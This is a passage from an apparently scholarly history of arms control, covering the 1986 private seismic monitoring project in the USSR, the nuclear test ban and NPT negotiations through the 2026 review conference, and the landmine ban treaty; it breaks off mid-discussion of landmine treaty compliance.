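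Geology explained the apparent Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit more simply than cheating did. The rock under the Kazakh test site absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced recordings more than twice as large as those of an equal American one at the same distance. Applying the Nevada scale to Soviet tests would therefore overestimate their yield. Several American seismologists had been pointing this out for years. Soviet censors were cutting every article on the alleged violations out of the Western journals that reached Soviet libraries, including the articles that cleared the Soviet Union.

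### From a Moscow workshop to a Kazakh hillside

The Americans had an inside ally in Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He had reviewed missile-defence proposals for the Soviet leadership, and in December 1984 he accompanied Gorbachev to Britain. After Gorbachev took power three months later, Velikhov became one of his close advisers. The project was partly Velikhov's idea. In October 1985 he proposed a non-governmental laboratory, paid for by private donors, to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, was independently planning something similar, and the American seismologist Charles Archambeau had already designed a system of stations around test sites for an international group of parliamentarians.

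These plans came together at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, which Velikhov organised with the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. Velikhov had just come back from advising on the damaged reactor at Chernobyl. On 28 May he and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

The participants disagree about whether Velikhov had permission to sign. In the 2026 account, he sought government approval over a weekend before signing. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who was at the workshop, says in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Both could be true if he consulted somebody lower down. *An appreciation*, a 2025 tribute by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, adds that the project met strong opposition when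 the Politburo discussed it, but that NRDC had moved quickly. Amramina and Pilipenko confirm that the defence ministry and the ministry that built the weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the Americans. These accounts don't establish what Gorbachev knew on 28 May, and Velikhov's friends have some reason to remember him as daring.

The next step is much better documented. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a report by the scientists who did the work, says the team established its first station on 9 July 1986. Amramina and Pilipenko put the Americans' arrival in August, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they were speaking to journalists in the Soviet Union on 7 July. The Soviet government had therefore allowed foreign instruments near its test site within six weeks of the agreement being signed. In the 1960s it had offered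 to host sealed boxes, but had fought hard over every visit by a foreign inspector.

The team began with portable seismometers. Workers then drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep in granite to shield permanent instruments from surface noise. The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and other private donors paid for most of the American share, which NRDC expected to cost $2.4 million in the first year. To calibrate the stations, the two sides set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. During one of these exercises in Kazakhstan, the recorder's pen began to move two minutes early, and many of those present thought someone had fired the charge too soon. A seismologist from San Diego immediately recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, and the explosion followed on schedule.

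The experiments showed that three stations at 200 to 300 kilometres could detect explosions at either test site down to about 0.01 kilotons. The size of the signal rises roughly in proportion to the size of the explosion, so a three-kiloton test muffled 300-fold in a cavern would look like a 0.01-kiloton test, just at the limit of detection. If the cavern muffled it only 30-fold, it would look like a 0.1-kiloton test and would be easy to detect.

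But a government planning to test secretly would be unlikely to do so near foreign seismometers. The stations could show that a known test site was quiet, but monitoring the rest of the Soviet Union required other instruments. On 1 August 1986, during the Soviet moratorium, a tremor occurred near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that the regional recordings could not show what it was, but that data from farther away showed it was an earthquake.

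The seismologists whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said that specialists had known most of the results beforehand. The two historians argue that officials who already have experts on their side will not pay for an experiment that might prove those experts wrong, so a private group had to. On this account, the experiment mattered more as a demonstration than as science, which seems about right. It also fits what happened on the Soviet side. Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the workshop, so the stations cannot have caused his decision, but they gave him a way to show Americans that he meant it. The scientists did reduce Soviet secrecy around the test site, though they were asking a leader who had a use for openness.

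### The House vote and the six years after it

On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for nuclear tests above one kiloton for a year from January 1987, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Paine had designed the measure for Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and made it reciprocal so that nobody could call it unilateral disarmament. Paine set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote, and Markey held up the first seismogram on the House floor. According to Paine, even advocates of a test ban had thought the measure could not pass.

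So the supporters certainly used the stations as an argument, but we can only infer whether the stations changed enough votes. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) claimed that the project led to the vote because moderates such as Les Aspin took it as a sign of a new Soviet attitude to verification. NRDC wrote this three months after the vote, while it was seeking support for the project. By the time of the vote, the Soviet moratorium had been running for a year, and the House had passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze before Paine joined Markey's staff in 1984. Many members were therefore willing to vote for restraint without seismic data. Statements from the moderates themselves, or a count of how they had intended to vote in June, would be better evidence.

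The vote did not stop any tests. Negotiators for the House and Senate dropped the cut-off that autumn, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. With the United States still testing, the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. Paine went to work for Senator Edward Kennedy and tried for two years to get the one-kiloton limit through the Senate, but failed.

Congress did obtain a promise to resume talks in stages, starting with better verification of the 1974 limit. In 1988 the two governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, with weapons scientists in charge. Paine regards this as an attempt to take the initiative away from NRDC, and says it could almost look like the two weapons establishments "colluding with one another to keep the whole thing going". But the measurements supported the outsiders' case. They helped confirm that the Soviet Union had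 kept to the 150-kiloton limit at its Kazakh site, and Paine says the seismic estimates proved more accurate than the administration's preferred method, which used a cable near the bomb. NRDC could not have settled these questions alone, because it had no nuclear explosions to measure.

In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty that allowed inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. NRDC had also used three stations, but the Soviet government had offered three sites in 1962, so the matching number is weak evidence that the governments copied NRDC. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) credits the official negotiations of the 1980s with changing attitudes to Soviet compliance and setting useful precedents.

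In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended American testing and required the government to negotiate a comprehensive ban. The law allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability, and ordered an end to testing by October 1996 if other countries stopped too. President Clinton then decided that the 15 tests were unnecessary. Evangelista (1995) says in *The paradox of state strength* that Clinton's break with the Reagan and Bush policy owed a great deal to Paine, Cochran and von Hippel.

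But by 1992 the Soviet Union, which had stopped testing in 1990, no longer existed. In 2013, Corden attributed the halt in testing to a declining reliance on nuclear weapons after the Cold War and a general wish to stop them spreading. The campaigners' contribution is easier to see in the details. They had kept a bill and the arguments for it alive for six years, and the condition about other countries resembles the reciprocal design of 1986. Congress might still have cut testing after the Soviet collapse without them, but it would have had less earlier work to draw on.

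The link from the law to the treaty is firmer, because the law required the negotiations. The halt in Russian and American testing and a promise the nuclear powers made to other states in 1995 also made the negotiations easier to finish. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

### Evangelista's paradox

Evangelista draws a general lesson from the difference in speed. A foreign scientist had little chance of reaching the leaders of the old Soviet state, where the party's Central Committee decided whether Soviet scientists could attend particular conferences abroad. But a leader who liked an idea brought to him by someone like Velikhov could overrule the ministries that objected. In the United States almost anyone could lobby Congress, including people who opposed the idea.

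NRDC dealt with both systems in the same year. American officials readily let it export sensitive instruments, but they would not let the Soviet seismologists travel to Nevada to choose sites unless the seismologists first agreed to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device. The Soviet team had to choose its sites from a distance and did not get to Nevada until 1988. Evangelista attributes the inconsistency to the number of junior and middle-ranking officials who each made part of the decision. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary, was angry to learn from Paine that American scientists were working in the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

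After the Soviet system opened up in the years following 1989, campaigners could speak freely but became less effective at getting their policies carried out. Military officers and weapons designers could now lobby in public too. In Kazakhstan a mass movement against testing drew thousands of people onto the streets, and by the spring of 1990 Moscow was planning to close the test site there. Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate outside the White House, but Evangelista finds that the movement had no effect on American plans.

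Some of the difference in speed between the closed Soviet state and the open American one came from their leaders, since in 1986 Gorbachev wanted a test ban and Reagan did not. Evangelista partly allows for this by saying that campaigners also need a favourable moment. In a closed state with an unwilling leader, they get neither access nor results. A decision that depends on one man is also easy to reverse. The Soviet moratorium lasted about 18 months, while the American halt of 1992, which took much longer to win, has outlasted five presidencies.

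The American strategists in Adler's account of the 1972 missile-defence treaty did not have to wait for someone like Velikhov, because many of them already worked in or near the government, which later used their ideas as a basis for its talks with Moscow. They were also asking for less than NRDC, which wanted the weapons laboratories to give up nuclear tests, which they relied on every year. NRDC had some connections, since DeWind knew people in the administration and Paine, once a convicted draft resister, went on to hold a top-secret clearance. But it still had to get its proposal into government from outside.

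### The comprehensive ban since 1996

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, have not. By early 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, according to the tribute to Velikhov. When the Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999, opponents repeatedly objected that other countries could cheat, although negotiators had by then designed a worldwide monitoring system. Sykes (2000) was not surprised, noting in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* that opponents had made this objection for 45 years. They also had an objection that seismic monitoring could not address. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records their argument that small modifications will gradually make existing warheads different from the versions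 the laboratories tested, so that only new tests can restore confidence in them.

States have observed the ban far better than its legal position would suggest. North Korea is the only country to have tested in this century. India and Pakistan never signed the treaty and tested in 1998, but neither has tested since. Their restraint is some evidence that the norm against testing influences states outside the treaty, though they may also have wanted to avoid sanctions or have learned enough from the 1998 tests.

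In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, and Vladimir Putin soon asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of secretly conducting small tests. Von Hippel and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the administration had given no evidence for the Russian tests and that its seismic evidence for possible Chinese tests was ambiguous. They also counted every nuclear-armed state except North Korea as still complying.

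## States without nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments without nuclear weapons could promise not to build any, which the nuclear powers wanted more than the information offered by scientists who monitored test sites. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, rests on that promise. Most of its members may not acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check that their civilian plants are not supplying a weapons programme. The exceptions are the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may not transfer nuclear weapons to others and must negotiate on disarmament. The other members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can claim help in developing it.

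A state's promise not to build nuclear weapons was most valuable to others when that state could otherwise have built them. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan, Italy, Sweden and India were all plausible candidates. Luxembourg was not, so other states did not need to offer it concessions in return for its promise. But even the capable states had limited leverage, because each also wanted its neighbours to make the promise. If one refused to sign, its rivals might refuse too, so threatening to withhold consent could hurt the state making the threat.

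### Ireland's resolutions, 1958 to 1961

Ireland had no prospect of building a bomb, so its influence is a fair test of what an outsider could do by argument and drafting. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in September 1958. The next month he published a draft resolution on nuclear disarmament and amendments to a resolution sponsored by the United States and sixteen other countries (Aiken, 1958). The State Department called the Irish idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. American officials tried to talk Aiken out of it, then concluded that further attempts would be futile.

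A United Nations document sets out the stages of Aiken's plan. The nuclear powers would first undertake not to supply weapons to anyone else. The Assembly would then call on all other states not to make or acquire them, and a convention would later make this binding, with UN supervision of civilian nuclear work. The Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the 1960 resolution asked only for voluntary and temporary restraint. In 1961 Ireland wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate an agreement.

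According to *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan 1961), a confidential report by one of the Irish delegates, Ireland showed its draft to both blocs before the session opened. To satisfy the Soviet Union, the Irish moved the mention of inspection from the operative part of the text to the preamble, where it carried less weight. To keep NATO's support, they did not ask states to refuse nuclear weapons that an ally wanted to station on their soil. Ireland also declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution that touched on this issue. The Swedish resolution passed by 58 votes to 10, and the United States and Britain were among those that opposed it in committee.

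France was the last obstacle because its delegates would have abstained in a vote. The Irish therefore suggested approving the resolution by acclamation, and a Peruvian delegate agreed to propose this. The General Assembly also adopted the resolution by acclamation on 4 December. In The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, a junior member of the Irish delegation later recalled the result as true unanimity, with no room for reservations. Ronan's report shows that France did have reservations and that the procedure hid them.

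New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that the resolution's two duties, for possessors not to transfer weapons and for others not to acquire them, became the treaty's first two articles. It is less clear whether Ireland changed what the nuclear powers wanted. Ronan thought his chances had improved because Washington and Moscow had both just mentioned the spread of weapons in their disarmament declarations. Aiken told the Assembly that the nuclear powers had so far resisted their allies' requests for weapons, which suggests they had reasons of their own for doing so.

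In a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe explains why the United States and the Soviet Union may both have wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the United States let its allies acquire the bomb, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same. Both superpowers would then lose influence over their allies without gaining much on each other, so they were better off stopping everyone. On this view, Ireland supplied the wording for an agreement that the two largest builders were coming to want anyway. That was still useful to them, because a proposal from either superpower would have looked like a trick to the other.

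### What the other states added at Geneva

The Geneva committee that had discussed the test ban took up the new treaty in 1965, with the same eight non-aligned members. That autumn the eight drafted a General Assembly resolution calling for an "acceptable balance" between the duties of states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the next two years arguing about a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. After the Americans dropped the plan, the two countries presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967.

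Those drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which imposed no duty. In September Mexico proposed an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate on a list of specific agreements, including a ban on all tests. The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, included an article on disarmament but left out Mexico's list. Sweden later got the phrase "at an early date" added to the article. The final version, Article VI, obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline for agreement.

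The August draft already recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Mexico and others strengthened this by adding a duty for states with the technology to help those without it. The draft also provided for a single conference, after five years, to review how the treaty was working. Sweden secured the option of further conferences every five years. Italy objected that no state should have to renounce nuclear weapons forever under an untested agreement, and the superpowers replaced the treaty's unlimited duration with a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the members would decide how long to extend it.

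The superpowers refused to accept deadlines for steps towards disarmament. They also refused to promise in the treaty never to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. Instead, they and Britain sponsored a Security Council resolution in June 1968 welcoming their stated intention to seek immediate help for a victim of nuclear attack. Each of the three had a veto in the Council, so the assurance was of little use to a state that feared one of them.

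The states without nuclear weapons did change the treaty's text, and judging by the drafts, the changes are unlikely to be a coincidence. But most of the provisions they won required the nuclear powers to talk, meet or help, and few restricted their arsenals. Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed". The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* lists this complaint alongside others about weak security guarantees. A journal article, *Is the NPT unraveling?*, explains that even a vague duty to disarm was necessary because few people at the time thought the other states would renounce the bomb indefinitely while five countries kept it. India decided the terms were not good enough and never signed.

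### The vote of 1995

Italy's time limit gave the states without nuclear weapons more direct leverage over the nuclear powers at the 1995 meeting than at any other. That spring the members met in New York to decide whether to extend the treaty forever or only for another fixed period. The nuclear powers badly wanted it to be permanent, but they needed the votes of roughly 90 of the 178 members, and only five members had nuclear weapons.

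Even so, the states without nuclear weapons had less leverage at the 1995 conference than their numbers suggest. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for permanent extension before the conference ended, so the nuclear powers could have won a vote. But if a large minority had opposed permanent extension, it would have been harder to ask every member to obey the treaty forever. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own small arsenal, proposed combining permanent extension with a set of principles and stronger reviews. Egypt and other Arab states insisted that the conference also address Israel, which had nuclear weapons and was not a member of the treaty. The conference adopted the package without a vote.

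| What the conference adopted in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | It opened for signature on time but has not entered into force |
| Talks on ending production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | A committee met briefly in 1998; there is no treaty |
| Systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | Large American and Russian cuts, with no agreed limit since February 2026 |
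| Consideration of stronger security guarantees, possibly in a binding agreement | No general agreement; some guarantees in regional treaties |
| Efforts towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone; a conference planned for 2012 never met |
| More thorough review conferences | Agreed final documents in 2000 and 2010; failures in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 |

The nuclear powers came closest to keeping the promise with a deadline, which was to finish the test ban by 1996. But the 1992 American law already required talks on the ban, and they had begun before the New York conference met. The cuts in arsenals also owed much to treaties that Washington and Moscow had signed in 1991 and 1993. The 1995 votes therefore explain at most part of either result. The Middle East resolution was more clearly a concession the United States made to get the extension, but it led to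 very little.

The review conferences continued to make promises for a time. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) mentions thirteen practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a plan of 64 actions in 2010. One of the thirteen steps was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. By then, other governments had no upcoming vote on the NPT's survival that they could use to penalise the United States for leaving.

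States without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty permanently in return for commitments, and they had no way to reverse the extension later. They could still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered their supreme interests. But if Egypt had withdrawn in protest at the lack of progress on the Middle East, Israel would have kept its weapons, other neighbours might have reconsidered their own promises, and Egypt would have risked sanctions. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. A member that stays can refuse to agree to a review conference's final document, but this puts little pressure on the nuclear powers when they do not much want a document either.

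### What suppliers and protectors could do

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Coe quotes evidence that US officials learned from the test how closely civilian exports and weapons were linked, and concluded that the treaty was insufficient on its own.

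From 1975 the main exporters of nuclear equipment met privately in London. The group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan. In guidelines published in 1978, its members agreed to sell certain items only if the buyer accepted inspections and promised not to use the items for explosives. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that could make bomb material. In 1992 they began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including any the buyers had built themselves.

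The customers had no vote on any of this, and some complained that the suppliers were restricting technology that the NPT had promised them. The rule applied even to states that had never joined the treaty, because they too needed to buy equipment. The suppliers also kept control of the rule, and in 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted closer relations and nuclear trade with India.

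Canada, West Germany and Japan had this influence without having nuclear weapons. Their participation-based leverage was purely commercial and came from selling reactors, fuel and parts. The United States had more than commercial leverage because some of the states it wanted to restrain also relied on American soldiers.

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It ratified the NPT in April 1975 while still negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the wider security relationship and financing for a power reactor. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan had been an NPT member since 1970 and was also working on plutonium extraction. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 to stop, but a secret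 programme continued. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

Joining the treaty did not end the programme in either place. The inspections it required made secret work riskier, and it gave American diplomats a promise to point to, but the threats concerned fuel, loans and protection. Protection alone had not been enough. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) observes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons despite American security guarantees. However, the guarantees gave Washington something it could threaten to withdraw.

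### Whether the treaty or the threats held states back

Supporters of the treaty can point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes. But most members may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Of thirteen statistical studies of the treaty's relationship to proliferation, six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

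Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) with similar characteristics, in which one country had joined and the other had not, and compared how often each group sought weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports their estimates. The probability of pursuing weapons was 6.65 per cent a year outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

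The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe. Two governments may have the same income, the same alliances and equally hostile neighbours, but one may have privately decided that a bomb would be a waste of money. If that government signs the treaty and the other does not, its earlier decision will look like an effect of the treaty. Governments that want a bomb also have strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can ever fully settle the question this way.

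*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), argues that selection works in the opposite direction for American threats of sanctions, which look useless because the states they influence most never appear among the cases. Suppose twelve governments would like a bomb. Ten depend heavily on the United States and never start a programme because they expect to lose aid and protection if they do. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue despite sanctions. The recorded success rate of sanctions is then zero out of two, although the threat of them prevented ten programmes.

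Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, using statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat believable, only states with few ties to the United States started programmes. South Korea and Taiwan fit his argument because they had started earlier, before they knew they were likely to face sanctions. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

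Miller's critics in the 2019 reviews mostly accept that sanctions mattered, but question how much of the decline they explain. Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time as the American sanctions laws, so part of the decline may be due to a shortage of equipment. Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was restraining its own allies. The states most dependent on the United States also often had its protection, and so had less need of a bomb. That protection was not enough to dissuade South Korea and Taiwan, but it may have been enough for others.

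No one can cleanly separate the effect of the treaty from that of American pressure. Bell (2023) lists persuading reluctant states to join the NPT among successful American policies against proliferation. If a government signed because the United States insisted, and then complied because the United States was watching, its compliance counts as evidence for both explanations. The case histories suggest that the treaty and American threats worked together, though the threats seem to have had more effect on the states most tempted to build nuclear weapons.

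### The 2026 review conference and the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT's members began meeting in New York on 27 April, and early drafts of their final document called directly on the two countries to negotiate a replacement. That passage was gone by the last day, along with any expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The states without nuclear weapons could not keep even a request for talks in the text, although Article VI already obliges the parties to hold them.

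The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward because he saw that the members did not agree on it. An important point of disagreement was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to international inspection, and Iran had not let inspectors back into those bombed the previous June. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran would not accept the criticism, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

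Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences keep making the mistake of letting one regional dispute hold up everything else. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously, which seems closer to the underlying problem. Even if the parties had agreed on Iran, the resulting document would not have called for a successor to New START, because that call had already been dropped.

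No country left the treaty over this. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda calls the treaty bent rather than broken, since its members still regard it as essential sixteen years after they last agreed on a final document. The restraint that came from American protection may be less secure. European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime* reports that doubts about the American commitment are adding to debates in South Korea and Japan about how to deter attack. A government that no longer expects the United States to defend it has less reason to fear losing that defence if it builds a bomb.

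## Weapons bans written without the main producers: landmines and nuclear weapons

NPT review conferences work by consensus, so a single member can block the final document. Several other arms-control forums have the same rule, which in practice lets the states that make a weapon veto any serious limit on it. Three times since the mid-1990s, campaigners and middle-sized governments have left such a forum and written a strict treaty with the states willing to join. The treaties covered antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017).

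States that write a weapons ban without American, Russian or Chinese agreement can prohibit the weapon outright instead of regulating it, but the ban doesn't bind those three countries. Supporters of this strategy expect the ban to work indirectly, by giving the weapon a bad name, shrinking its market, and making it awkward for generals to use alongside allies who have given it up. If they are right, some states outside the treaty should change their conduct too.

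### How the landmine ban left Geneva

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it or touches it, including a farmer twenty years after the war. Six organisations that treated the injured, cleared mines or documented abuses founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. One of them, Human Rights Watch (2026), still contributes to the campaign's annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. Most published figures on mines come from that report, so people who campaigned for the ban also produce the main record of its success.

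The campaign soon had an ally in the U.S. Senate, Patrick Leahy of Vermont. In October 1992 Congress passed his one-year ban on American exports of antipersonnel mines, and later renewed it.

International law at the time restricted where armies could lay landmines but did not ban making, keeping or selling them. In September 1995, members of the 1980 convention that covered mines met in Vienna to strengthen it. They failed to agree and resumed in Geneva the next year. Because they decided by consensus, the protocol they adopted in May 1996 contained only what China, Russia, India and other large military powers would accept. Armies could go on using mines that a metal detector could find, but any laid outside fenced and marked areas had to destroy themselves after a set time. Governments could postpone these requirements for nine years. But by then about forty governments had said they supported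 a total ban, and some of them had begun meeting separately with the campaigners.

Canada invited these governments to Ottawa that October. Full participants had to endorse the meeting's declaration in favour of a ban, and everyone else could only observe. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had negotiated. He had not cleared this with Canada's allies, and several were annoyed. Austria supplied a draft. The United States tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another consensus body, where negotiations never began. In August 1997 the United States changed course and joined the final talks in Oslo.

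About ninety governments took part in Oslo, and a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The American delegation asked for several changes:

- an exception for Korea, where mines were part of the plan for stopping an invasion from the north
- a definition that would let the United States keep canisters scattering antitank and antipersonnel mines together
- either a nine-year postponement of some duties, or a rule that the treaty would start only after all five permanent members of the Security Council and three-quarters of past producers and users had joined
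- a right to withdraw when a state's supreme interests were at stake
- stricter verification

The second version of the delay would have restored the producers' veto, which the other states had left Geneva to escape. The Americans asked for an extra day to find support, did not find enough, and withdrew their proposals on 17 September. The next day the conference adopted the treaty, which allows no reservations. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over.

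*Reversing the Gun Sights*, a 1998 article by the political scientist Richard Price, explains how campaigners without votes or weapons gained influence. They linked the case against mines to an old and widely accepted principle, that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to show why they needed mines. Retired officers helped with that second step. A study for the Red Cross, written by a retired British brigadier, reviewed 26 conflicts and found little evidence that mines had decided any of them. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Officials probably listened to these men because they had commanded troops, so the campaign does not deserve credit for all of their influence.

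The campaign's effect on the wording is easier to see. The 1996 protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and campaigners had attacked "primarily" as a loophole for any weapon with a second purpose. The 1997 treaty omits the word. Campaigners did not get everything they wanted, since the treaty still permits anti-tampering devices on antitank mines.

### What the non-parties did

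In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Mine use by governments still fell over the following decade. *Landmine Monitor* counted as many as fifteen governments using antipersonnel mines in its 2001 edition, and only one, Myanmar, in its 2010 edition. Of the more than fifty states that had once produced the mines, about forty stopped, including the United States, Egypt and Israel, none of which joined the treaty. Open trade between governments almost disappeared, and China, India, Pakistan and Russia announced limits on exports.

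The treaty cannot have started the decline in exports, because the American ban came five years earlier and other countries' moratoria soon followed that ban. The campaign may well have started it, since Leahy was working with one of the campaign's founding groups. In that case, though, the first large effect on a builder came through a national law and an ally in the Senate.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower examines how states outside the landmine treaty acted and what they said. He argues that the treaty created expectations even for governments that rejected it. Non-parties attended its meetings as observers and said they shared its humanitarian aims. They had once treated mines as ordinary equipment, but now tended to defend them as a temporary or exceptional need. China, a non-party, votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Such statements are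 easy to make, but once a government has called a weapon regrettable, critics can quote it when it lays more mines.

American policy, Bower's most important case, moved both toward and away from the Mine Ban Treaty. Clinton said in 1998 that the United States would join by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004, though he gave up mines that do not self-destruct. Barack Obama promised in 2014 to stop producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines and to use them only in Korea. Donald Trump removed the geographical limit in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine in November 2024.

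Under all five presidents up to that point, American forces had hardly used landmines. After the Gulf War of 1991, the only known case was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The restraint lasted through administrations that disliked the treaty, which suggests that it had a more durable cause than presidential preference. Stigma may explain it, as may the treaty membership of most of the allies fighting beside American troops. But American forces were also mostly attacking and patrolling in those years, and an army on the move has little use for minefields. The record itself is now in some doubt. The Los Angeles Times article *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* mentions a report by the investigative group Bellingcat, based on satellite imagery, suggesting that American aircraft dropped mines in Iran early in the current war. The White House has declined to comment.

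India and Pakistan, also non-parties, gave an earlier and clearer warning of the treaty's limits. When they came close to war in 2001 and 2002, both laid mines along their border on a scale not seen for years, apparently without hesitating for long. The treaty was then gaining members quickly, and its reputation was at its highest.

### Whether the signatories were giving anything up

The selection problem also arises in judging members' conduct. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tested the treaty over the period 2000 to 2009 in some of the hardest places, countries with recent civil wars. They chose countries where Geneva Call was active, a Swiss organisation that asks armed groups, which cannot join treaties, to sign their own pledge against mines.

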